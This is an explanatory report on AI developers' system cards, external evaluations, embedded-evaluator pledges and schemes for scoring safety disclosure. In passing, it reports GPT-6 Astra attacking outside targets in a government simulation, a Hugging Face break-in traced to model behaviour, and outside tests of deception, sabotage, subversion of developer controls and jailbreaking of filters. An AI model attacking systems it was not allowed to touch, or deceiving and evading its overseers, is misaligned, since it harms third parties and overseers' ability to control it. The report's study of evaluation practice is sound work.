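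Amazon had a similar problem with a different tool. In 2025, after scanning public web data it wanted to use for training, it sent about 1.1 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that passes such reports to the police. Human reviewers later found that 99.60% of the reports were false positives. Amazon withdrew those, leaving 4,376 verified cases.

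OpenAI's classifier did much better on the images OpenAI tested. Human reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags on live images as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. OpenAI also estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing system while finding about as many abusive ones, and that its flags are about twice as likely to be correct. The second estimate follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% of the flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct.

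Neither figure measures how many abusive images both systems miss, because in live use reviewers mostly look at flagged images. The prepared test set is better for measuring misses because people have labelled every image in it. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on this set, the classifier's main signal found 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed abusive images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as those of other groups.

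Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Margaret Mitchell, one of the inventors of the model card, still praise OpenAI for publishing this. They say that other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs are better or worse. They count the detail on precision and recall, and the results by estimated age, race and sex, among the things that are new. A platform can use these to choose its own threshold for flagging and decide where it needs more human review. That review matters even at 72% precision. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI approves access only for organisations that have a way to review and report flagged images.

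Rodriguez and colleagues still want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the racial gap and show improvement. They also want the field to agree on standard measures and better categories, since American racial labels don't describe skin tone or other physical features.

Seven months earlier, in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had listed what a good card should contain. They wanted developers to disclose whether they trained their classifiers on confirmed abuse images or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator, a method that can miss images where the child's face isn't visible. OpenAI discloses that it trained its classifier on NCMEC's data from past cases. François and colleagues also asked for error rates by region and skin tone, and separate rates for photographs and AI-generated images. OpenAI's contents list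 has no separate entry for any of these breakdowns.

### What happens after release

A card published on launch day can't describe the harm that the public's use of the model will cause. It can describe what happened with the previous model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card does a little of this. Its chart of realistic traffic includes how often GPT-5.4 gave forbidden answers in actual use, but not whether anyone acted on those answers or came to harm.

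Developers publish some of the later evidence outside the cards. OpenAI has a report on the child-safety cases it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. OpenAI warns that it may submit several reports about one user or one image, so the total isn't a count of offenders or victims. A rise could also mean better detection rather than more abuse.

In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid responses to jailbreaks among its protections against biological and chemical misuse. Readers can see from this list how the company plans to notice failures. To judge whether the plan works, they would need the number of confirmed jailbreaks, how long each one kept working, and how many harmless requests the filters blocked. Anthropic doesn't give those numbers where it lists the protections.

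OpenAI will soon have similar evidence about ChatGPT. According to Business Standard, the chatbot now shows a warning when it detects an attempt to find or create child abuse material, removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. OpenAI could publish how many people receive a warning, how many try again, and how many warnings were mistakes. It could also compare its forecast of 0.056% for harassment with GPT-5.5's actual rate and publish both figures in the next card.

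## What do external evaluators add?

Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it ran most of the evaluations itself. It also brought in external evaluators, whose results contributed to its risk ratings and its decision to launch. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes their work as a supplement to its own tests.

Outside testing is a small part of most cards, but it can change a reader's view of a model. Outsiders have less reason to hope for a good score, and they may try something the developer didn't. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the off-limits system in OpenAI's own test, but it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs in one version of a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Readers who saw only OpenAI's result might have thought the problem was solved. The institute didn't publish its own report until September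 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release. Until then, customers mostly had OpenAI's account of the institute's findings.

The table gives the terms of eight outside tests from June to November 2026, as far as the developers or the testers stated them.

| Model | Tester | Subject | Time and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | AI research | an early version, better at AI research than the released one |
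| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | AI research | 10 business days through the API, five tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | breaking the cybersecurity filters | 74 hours, more than 6,500 requests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | deception and sabotage | three days |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | control of written reasoning | summaries of the reasoning, through the ordinary user interface |
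| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | cyberattacks | 226 hard challenges |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research | deception and sabotage | the model, compared with pre-release versions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | AI research | a pre-release version through the API, 38 software tasks |

The terms for Opus 5.5 come from METR (2026), those for Sol from Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, and the rest from the system cards. Other outside evaluators have examined narrower subjects. Eleos, for example, has examined model welfare. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with its British counterpart to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

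### What can weaken an outside result?

Time is the most obvious limit. METR wanted a quick upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, but the model did too well on the 38 tasks for the results to provide one. METR would have needed to develop harder tasks, and it wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Evaluators who get a model for a few days mostly have to use the tests they already have, which may be too easy for a new model.

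The version of the model that evaluators test also matters. A more capable early version, like the one METR had of Mythos 5.2, can make the product look more dangerous than it is, but testing only the final version can miss earlier dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release couldn't have caught it. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and that risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Evaluators therefore need the final version to check claims about the product, and earlier versions to learn about the danger inside the company.

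Readers also need to know whether the safeguards were on during a test, since results with them on are weak evidence of what someone who stole the model could do.

Payment and developer review can also affect what an evaluator writes. METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR may well have rejected any change it disagreed with, but readers of the card can't see what changed.

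A right to block publication is worse, even if every published review is honest. If evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and developers block two of the critical ones, readers see two critical reviews out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%.

Anthropic had such a right over a review of the misalignment section of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change while Anthropic reviewed their work. They also call the work relatively lightweight, because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. These disclosures let readers judge how much weight to give the review.

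Finally, the developer usually decides how prominently to report an outside result. Anthropic, for example, left the research-sabotage result out of the Fable 5 summary.

### What evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) checked how often reports on AI evaluations give this kind of context. It rated 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on whether they covered each subject comprehensively, minimally or not at all. The ratings measure only the reporting, so a report that fully described a badly run test could still score well.

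| Subject | Reports that omitted it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 2 |
| Limitations | 2 |
| Assumptions | 8 |
| The evaluators' expertise | 8 |
| Access to the model, computing power and time | 13 |
| Any form of review | 14 |
| The evaluators' background | 17 |
| How evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest, contracts | 17 |
| When the results would go out of date | 20 |

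Even the three reports that covered selection, conflicts or contracts mostly described the people hired to provide human baselines, rather than the evaluators.

The researchers hand-picked a small sample of 20 reports. Thirteen are developers' own papers and cards, and the other seven come from Apollo, METR and the British and American institutes. On the study's scale from 0 to 2, those seven average about 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the developers' reports. The outside evaluators were only a little better than developers at explaining their own circumstances. Only three of the seven reports gave any information about access and resources, and none disclosed how the evaluators were chosen or what contract they worked under.

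Reporting practice has improved since then, at least at METR. Its summary for Opus 5.5 covers payment, time, the number of tasks and Anthropic's editing rights. Its November reports on Anthropic open with a statement about redactions.

The missing expiry conditions still matter because a product can change after it is tested. For example, the results of an outside test of Fable 5's biology filters in June would no longer have applied once Anthropic loosened the filters in August.

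### METR and the pace of AI research at Anthropic

METR examined the automation of AI research at Anthropic several times in 2026. The amount of evidence it had varied widely, and its conclusions changed as its access improved.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the risk from automated research as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, but METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

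METR also had non-public evidence from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions about the report. METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer shows that checking a developer's reasoning can be as useful as running another test.

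In June, METR had API access to Mythos 5 and "a small amount of additional information" from Anthropic. The model generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR also saw it misread detailed instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't automate leading projects lasting several weeks and called its results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

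Anthropic wrote that it interpreted METR's findings as "consistent with our own determination" that the model was below the threshold. The card's summary covers this in one sentence, which states that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. Only the full section mentions that METR failed to find an upper bound and wanted more time and information.

"Consistent" means that a result doesn't contradict a claim. How much the result supports the claim depends on how likely that result would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is below the threshold. A quick test gives a consistent result 90% of the time for models below the threshold and 60% of the time for models above it. A consistent result raises the reader's confidence only from 80% to about 86%. If models above the threshold would produce that result just 5% of the time,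 confidence would rise to nearly 99%. Anthropic and METR could truthfully call the result "consistent" in either case.

The evaluator may also have answered a different question from the developer. Anthropic's threshold includes a dramatic acceleration of research, and a test of one model on 38 tasks is weak evidence of how fast research is progressing across the company. For Opus 5.5, METR said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Such a test provides some evidence about capability, but it does not confirm the developer's verdict.

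METR got much better evidence in the autumn. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR saw internal test scores and data about training, and interviewed the people who build the models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It ruled out greater computing power as the cause. It thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that these couldn't explain why it had lasted.

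METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had said they hadn't. This is a big change from June. It may partly reflect newer models, but METR was now also looking at the whole company and could see evidence that API tests would not have provided.

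In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers therefore still have to rely on METR's judgment, which deserves more trust than Anthropic's here because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

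The finding also can't be used directly to judge a system card. thezvi notes that METR's estimate of about 1.9 times refers to an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2, but he thinks the two models are close enough that Anthropic couldn't confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold a few days later. That seems right, given METR's wide range.

### How much assurance does current practice give?

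*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an outside audit can justify. The scale was published in January, before most of the tests above.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
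| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

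Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies because a test of one model can miss weak security, poor decisions or dangerous internal use. They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings remain valid, which none of the reports in the Audit Cards sample did. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would get more work if developers followed this advice. The paper's comparison with financial auditing, where outsiders routinely see confidential records, is still a good one.

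Most of the outside tests in system cards seem to belong at or below AAL-1. METR had ten days of API access to Opus 5.5, which gave it useful evidence about that one system but little ability to check what Anthropic told it. METR's autumn investigation comes close to AAL-2 because it covered the company and used a lot of non-public information, but it addressed only one kind of risk, and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish.

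METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an earlier step in the same direction. It examined the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The UK institute got less access when it tested Astra's reasoning six months later, so access depends on the agreement and doesn't simply improve with time.

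### Have Anthropic and OpenAI kept their pledges?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their publications. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it considers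 the redactions justified.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also generally withholds the model architecture from the team, because METR's researchers may also work with its competitors. The team has to keep its work separate even from METR colleagues working on other projects with Anthropic.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access so far. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier can publish without its approval, but those in the lower tier need its permission. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lower tier. It may get all the access it needs for a narrow review, but Anthropic can still stop it from publishing an unwelcome result on one of the most dangerous subjects in the card.

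METR's November reports don't yet show how well the new terms work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from them. That is much broader than the categories it announced in October, which suggests that the work began under an older agreement. The right to publish will be less useful than it sounds if Anthropic can still remove most of the best evidence under the new terms.

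OpenAI has kept its pledge only in part. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it announced pilots with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside the company for four months.
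- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.

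These are substantial projects, but the evaluators have less access than employees do. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and speak only to staff OpenAI has selected. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it would make the company look bad.

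Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo may therefore use an employee's tip to guide its investigation but never be able to publish it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that developers signed in September, and doesn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. His reading seems correct, since an employee could normally choose whom to talk to. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may still expand access.

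Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The terms announced so far mostly concern what evaluators can see and publish. A critical report could embarrass a company into delaying a model, but only if it came out before the model's release, and Apollo hasn't said when its four months at OpenAI will begin.

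## How should the quality of disclosure be judged?

Most people will never have the access that METR's team has at Anthropic, so they have to judge developers by what they publish. Researchers have devised several schemes for scoring developers this way, and the results differ widely. xAI gets about 80% under one scheme, 14 points out of 100 under another and an F under a third, largely because the schemes measure different things.

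### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM is a checklist for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. They did not design this version for red teaming or trials with human participants.

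| Category | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | which harm the test concerns, which scores would be alarming or reassuring, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | how many questions there are and of what kind, who wrote the marking scheme, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools |
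| Model performance | 3 | the scores, their margins of error, and the results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | how well people do on the test and who they were, or why there is no human score |
| Results interpretation | 5 | what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long staff had to think about it before release |

No single test is judged on all 28 criteria, because three apply only if people mark the answers and three others apply only if a model does.

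Each criterion is worth one point. A report gets half a point for meeting a stated minimum and the full point for meeting a longer list of requirements. For margins of error, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and full credit also requires stating how many times the developer ran the test. For thresholds, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. Full credit requires stating the actual range of scores, the reason for choosing it, and whether the developer chose it before running the test.

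STREAM doesn't cover AI research, but if it did, OpenAI would get at most half a point for Astra's bug-finding test, because the company discussed the score without giving the threshold.

Developers get credit only for what is in the report. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores, the developer still has to repeat them, because readers can't be expected to look for them elsewhere. Developers may leave out dangerous details if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and vouches for them in the report. This is close to the controlled tier of disclosure that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed.

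A developer can get a high STREAM score even if its tests were poor or its model is unsafe. Suppose one developer tests its model with a single careless prompt and describes this exactly, while another spends three months on elicitation and sums it up in a sentence. The careless developer would get the better score for elicitation. There is some sense in this, because readers could see the careless developer's mistake and discount its result, but they would have to take the other developer's word that its elicitation was thorough.

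### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, three of STREAM's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, used it to assess the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers were not knowingly ignoring it.

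For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately. All three then discussed each judgment and sent the results to the companies, which could object. (Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini.)

The comparison has 23 criteria, presumably because each set of alternatives counts as one criterion. At least one report fully met 8 of them. On another 8, the best result was partial credit, and no report met the remaining 7 even partially.

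| Report | Best-documented test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Claude 4 | a set of laboratory biology questions | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | virology questions and weapons-related questions (a tie) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

These figures are generous because they describe each report's best test and count partly met criteria as met. On another of OpenAI's tests, long-form questions about biological risk, the o3 report at least partly met only 8 of 22 criteria. If all 11 criteria in o3's best result were only partly met, its score under STREAM's half-point rule would be 5.5 out of 20, or 28%.

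The developers could improve their disclosure a lot by copying one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Each could add what is missing in a few sentences.

Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but left out human scores, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than those models. Reed and colleagues added the human scores, which Google could have looked up just as easily in the papers behind the tests, and found that the model had beaten experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

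All three reports omitted, among other things, a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning and reasoning, which greatly affects what a high score means. Secrecy is a weak reason to leave out even one question, since a developer can redact the name of the virus. OpenAI had already published redacted questions in 2024.

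Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, and the Fable 5 card of June 2026 fits this. The card gives notable scores for its automated biology tests, which cover much of what STREAM requires on thresholds. But it would probably still fall short of STREAM in explaining what would have changed Anthropic's mind about novel weapons.

### How an easier format hid o3's progress

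The virology test comes in two formats. In the easier one, the model picks a single correct answer from a list. In the harder one, which the test's makers at SecureBio recommend, it has to identify every correct answer. On a question with five options, random guessing would be right one time in five in the easier format and one time in 31 in the harder one.

OpenAI used the easier format for the o3 report. SecureBio later tested the same two models in the harder format.

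| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | none |
| Find all the correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

In the harder format, o3 got about a quarter more virology questions right than the older model, but readers of the o3 report would have concluded that it was no better at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may be close to the highest score the easier format allows, so that format could no longer show which of two strong models was better.

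OpenAI stated which format it used, but did not say that this format was easier than the test's main one or that the choice could affect the comparison. STREAM requires developers to flag such differences and explain them briefly. OpenAI did this well for its test on laboratory protocols, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio made its recommendation only after the o3 report was published. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

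The same omission could also mislead readers in the opposite direction. The expert virologists' average of 22.1% comes from the harder format, in which o3 scored 44%, twice as high. Anyone who compared the experts' average with o3's 59% in the easier format would think the model scored nearly three times as high. So the easier format made o3 look no better than o1 and made both models look further ahead of the experts than they were.

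This mattered because OpenAI already considered its models close to its danger threshold for biology. A flat score from one model to the next suggests there is time to prepare, while a nine-point rise suggests there may not be much.

### Three broader schemes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about the way they make and sell AI. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern how people get it and use it. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk tests.

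Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, prepared their own transparency reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two of the researchers then separately scored every indicator, and the companies could dispute the results.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

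The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues present the fall as a loss of earlier progress. The two years are hard to compare directly, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and the set of companies changed. But stricter indicators alone probably don't explain Meta's 29-point fall, since Amazon was scored on the same new indicators and fell by only 2.

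In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built a program that searches the web for what a model's developer has published on each of a list of subjects. Three language models then score the coverage of each subject as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote. Running the whole process for 50 models cost less than $3.

This work is worth automating because the same information appears under many different section names. In a sample of documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

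Unlike the Transparency Index, the Atlas gives more weight to safety:

| Section of the Atlas | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation (jailbreaks, deception, made-up facts and similar) | 25% |
| Critical risk (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety, privacy) | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5% |
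| Risk mitigations | 4% |

Some subjects are weighted oddly. A developer gets two points for describing what a model accepts as input, but only one for reporting red-team results. The paper also gives the number of subjects as 23, although its table lists 36.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most other developers scored below 60%. The biggest gap was deception, on which the 50 models lost 148 points in total. Deception is worth four points per model, so they lost 148 of a possible 200, or 74%. By the same calculation, they lost 62% of the points for made-up facts and 58% of those for child safety.

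The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected the evidence, partly from a survey that five of the companies answered, and seven outside experts gave letter grades. Each expert graded only the domains they knew about and decided how much each indicator mattered. A company's overall grade is the average of its six domain grades, so the four indicators on governance together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

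| Company | Overall grade (A+ is 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |

All five companies scored at least as high on information sharing as they did overall, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored noticeably higher. The grades are based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they don't reflect the cards for Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

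### Why the scores disagree

Much of the gap between 80% and 40 points could come from the choice of subjects. A developer that described everything in the Atlas perfectly except its training data (15 points) and its hardware, software and energy use (5 points) would still score 80%.

A developer that disclosed nothing about how it made its model would lose 34 points on the Transparency Index. It would lose another 19 if it also disclosed nothing about who uses the model, what effect that use has and how it monitors for problems after release. The Atlas doesn't cover any of these subjects, so the same developer could score 80% on the Atlas but no more than 47 on the Transparency Index, even if neither set of graders made a mistake.

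Real companies resemble this example. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each got at most 3 of the 34 points for what went into their models.

Some of the difference between 14 and 80 for xAI may also reflect a real improvement in what the company publishes. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, which had no card, whereas Mamirov and colleagues examined the documents for Grok 4.1, which had one.

A company can describe its tests clearly and still ignore the results. xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index despite publishing better documents. The institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure for taking dangerous test results into account when deciding whether to release a model.

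The schemes also differ in how much a developer has to disclose to get credit. A scheme could require a developer to mention a subject, describe how a test worked, or give evidence that supports the conclusion, and far fewer companies meet the stricter standards. In the Transparency Index, 9 of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered. Only 4 published the results of risk tests when they released the model, and only IBM provided the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

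The o3 virology result shows why the distinction matters, because a check only for whether the subject was mentioned would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI mentioned the subject and gave a score, which could well earn a "detailed" from the Atlas's graders. It described the method only in part, a gap that STREAM detects. The result also did not support the natural conclusion that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

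None of the schemes reliably tests whether a result supports a conclusion. STREAM gets readers most of the facts they need to judge this themselves. The Safety Index's experts do judge it, but they give a single grade to a whole domain, so readers can't tell from a C+ for risk assessment whether the weak point is the biology tests, the cyber tests or the lack of outside review.

Scores based on documents also can't detect false statements. Under STREAM, a made-up result with a confidence interval would score higher than an honest result without one. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. Anyone who scores documents has the same limitation.

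### Can the scores be trusted?

Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing their language models' labels with those of human graders, so the Atlas's error rate is unknown. Having three models vote reduces errors only if the models make different mistakes. STREAM requires developers who use a model to grade answers to state whether they checked it against people or another model, and it seems fair to expect the same of researchers who use models to grade developers' disclosures.

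The best evidence on this comes from a test of a similar tool. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to look for information about six companies and compared its results with their own. For the average company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on 8 of the 100 indicators, but found information they had missed on 13. It was good at finding facts scattered over many web pages. It was worse at questions about data and computing power, probably because these require close reading of a few long documents.

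System cards are long and require close reading, so this is not encouraging for the Atlas. The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and it often took an expert to notice. If scoring were fully automatic, such a passage could change a score from "absent" to "mentioned" or even "detailed". Models should probably search for the passages and leave the scoring to people.

Human scorers disagree too, but they can measure how much. The two scorers for the Transparency Index agreed 89.4% of the time. Two people awarding points at random would have agreed only about 57% of the time, given that companies averaged about 31 points before they replied to their scores, so the indicators seem reasonably clear. The Safety Index is harder to assess because the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone chose C, or that half chose A and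 half chose F.

#### Rewards for length

A scheme that gives credit for "detailed" coverage wherever it appears favors developers that publish a lot. The Atlas's program searches blog posts, technical reports and code repositories as well as cards, so every extra document is another chance to find coverage that earns credit.

STREAM is less vulnerable because most of its criteria require particular facts, such as the number of questions or the graders' qualifications. McCaslin and colleagues found when writing their own examples that many criteria can be met in a few sentences. The 2025 comparison also suggests that length has little effect on the score. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 was almost four times as long as OpenAI's for o3 and covered more subjects, but each card met 11 criteria at least partly on its best biology benchmark.

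The Transparency Index also rewards the effort companies put into responding to its researchers. After the companies saw their first scores, they clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The process makes some new information public, because the researchers publish the companies' reports. But a company with staff to spare for emails and meetings will look more open than an equally open company without them, and people who read only its system card won't see the new information.

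#### Ticking boxes

Once a scoring scheme is public, developers can write their disclosures to score well on it. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies may concentrate on the subjects with the highest weights. They reply that graders look for substance, not just a heading, and that comparisons between companies and over time would expose cheating. This may stop developers from getting full credit for empty sections, but it wouldn't stop them from writing a long and specific account of an easy test.

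Some of the other schemes' rules also allow points without much disclosure:

- In the Transparency Index, a company can get a point for stating that it doesn't have some piece of information and naming the supplier that does. A developer that rents its computers could get credit for energy use without giving a figure.
- In the Safety Index, one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could reject that policy and still be completely open about its models.
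- In STREAM, a developer can get full credit for explaining why it has no human scores, as long as the explanation is specific, for example by including the estimated cost of getting them.

STREAM's rule is the easiest to defend, since readers learn something from a good explanation. But over time it could lead every developer to copy the same standard excuses from earlier cards. The best protection is probably to choose criteria that a developer can't meet without revealing something. McCaslin and colleagues tried to do this by replacing vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with precise ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key.

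### Where the schemes agree

Despite their different scores, the schemes have six items largely in common. The table shows the form each one takes.

| Item | STREAM | Transparency Index | Atlas | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harms considered | a threat model for each test | a list of risks | five critical risks | methods of identifying risks |
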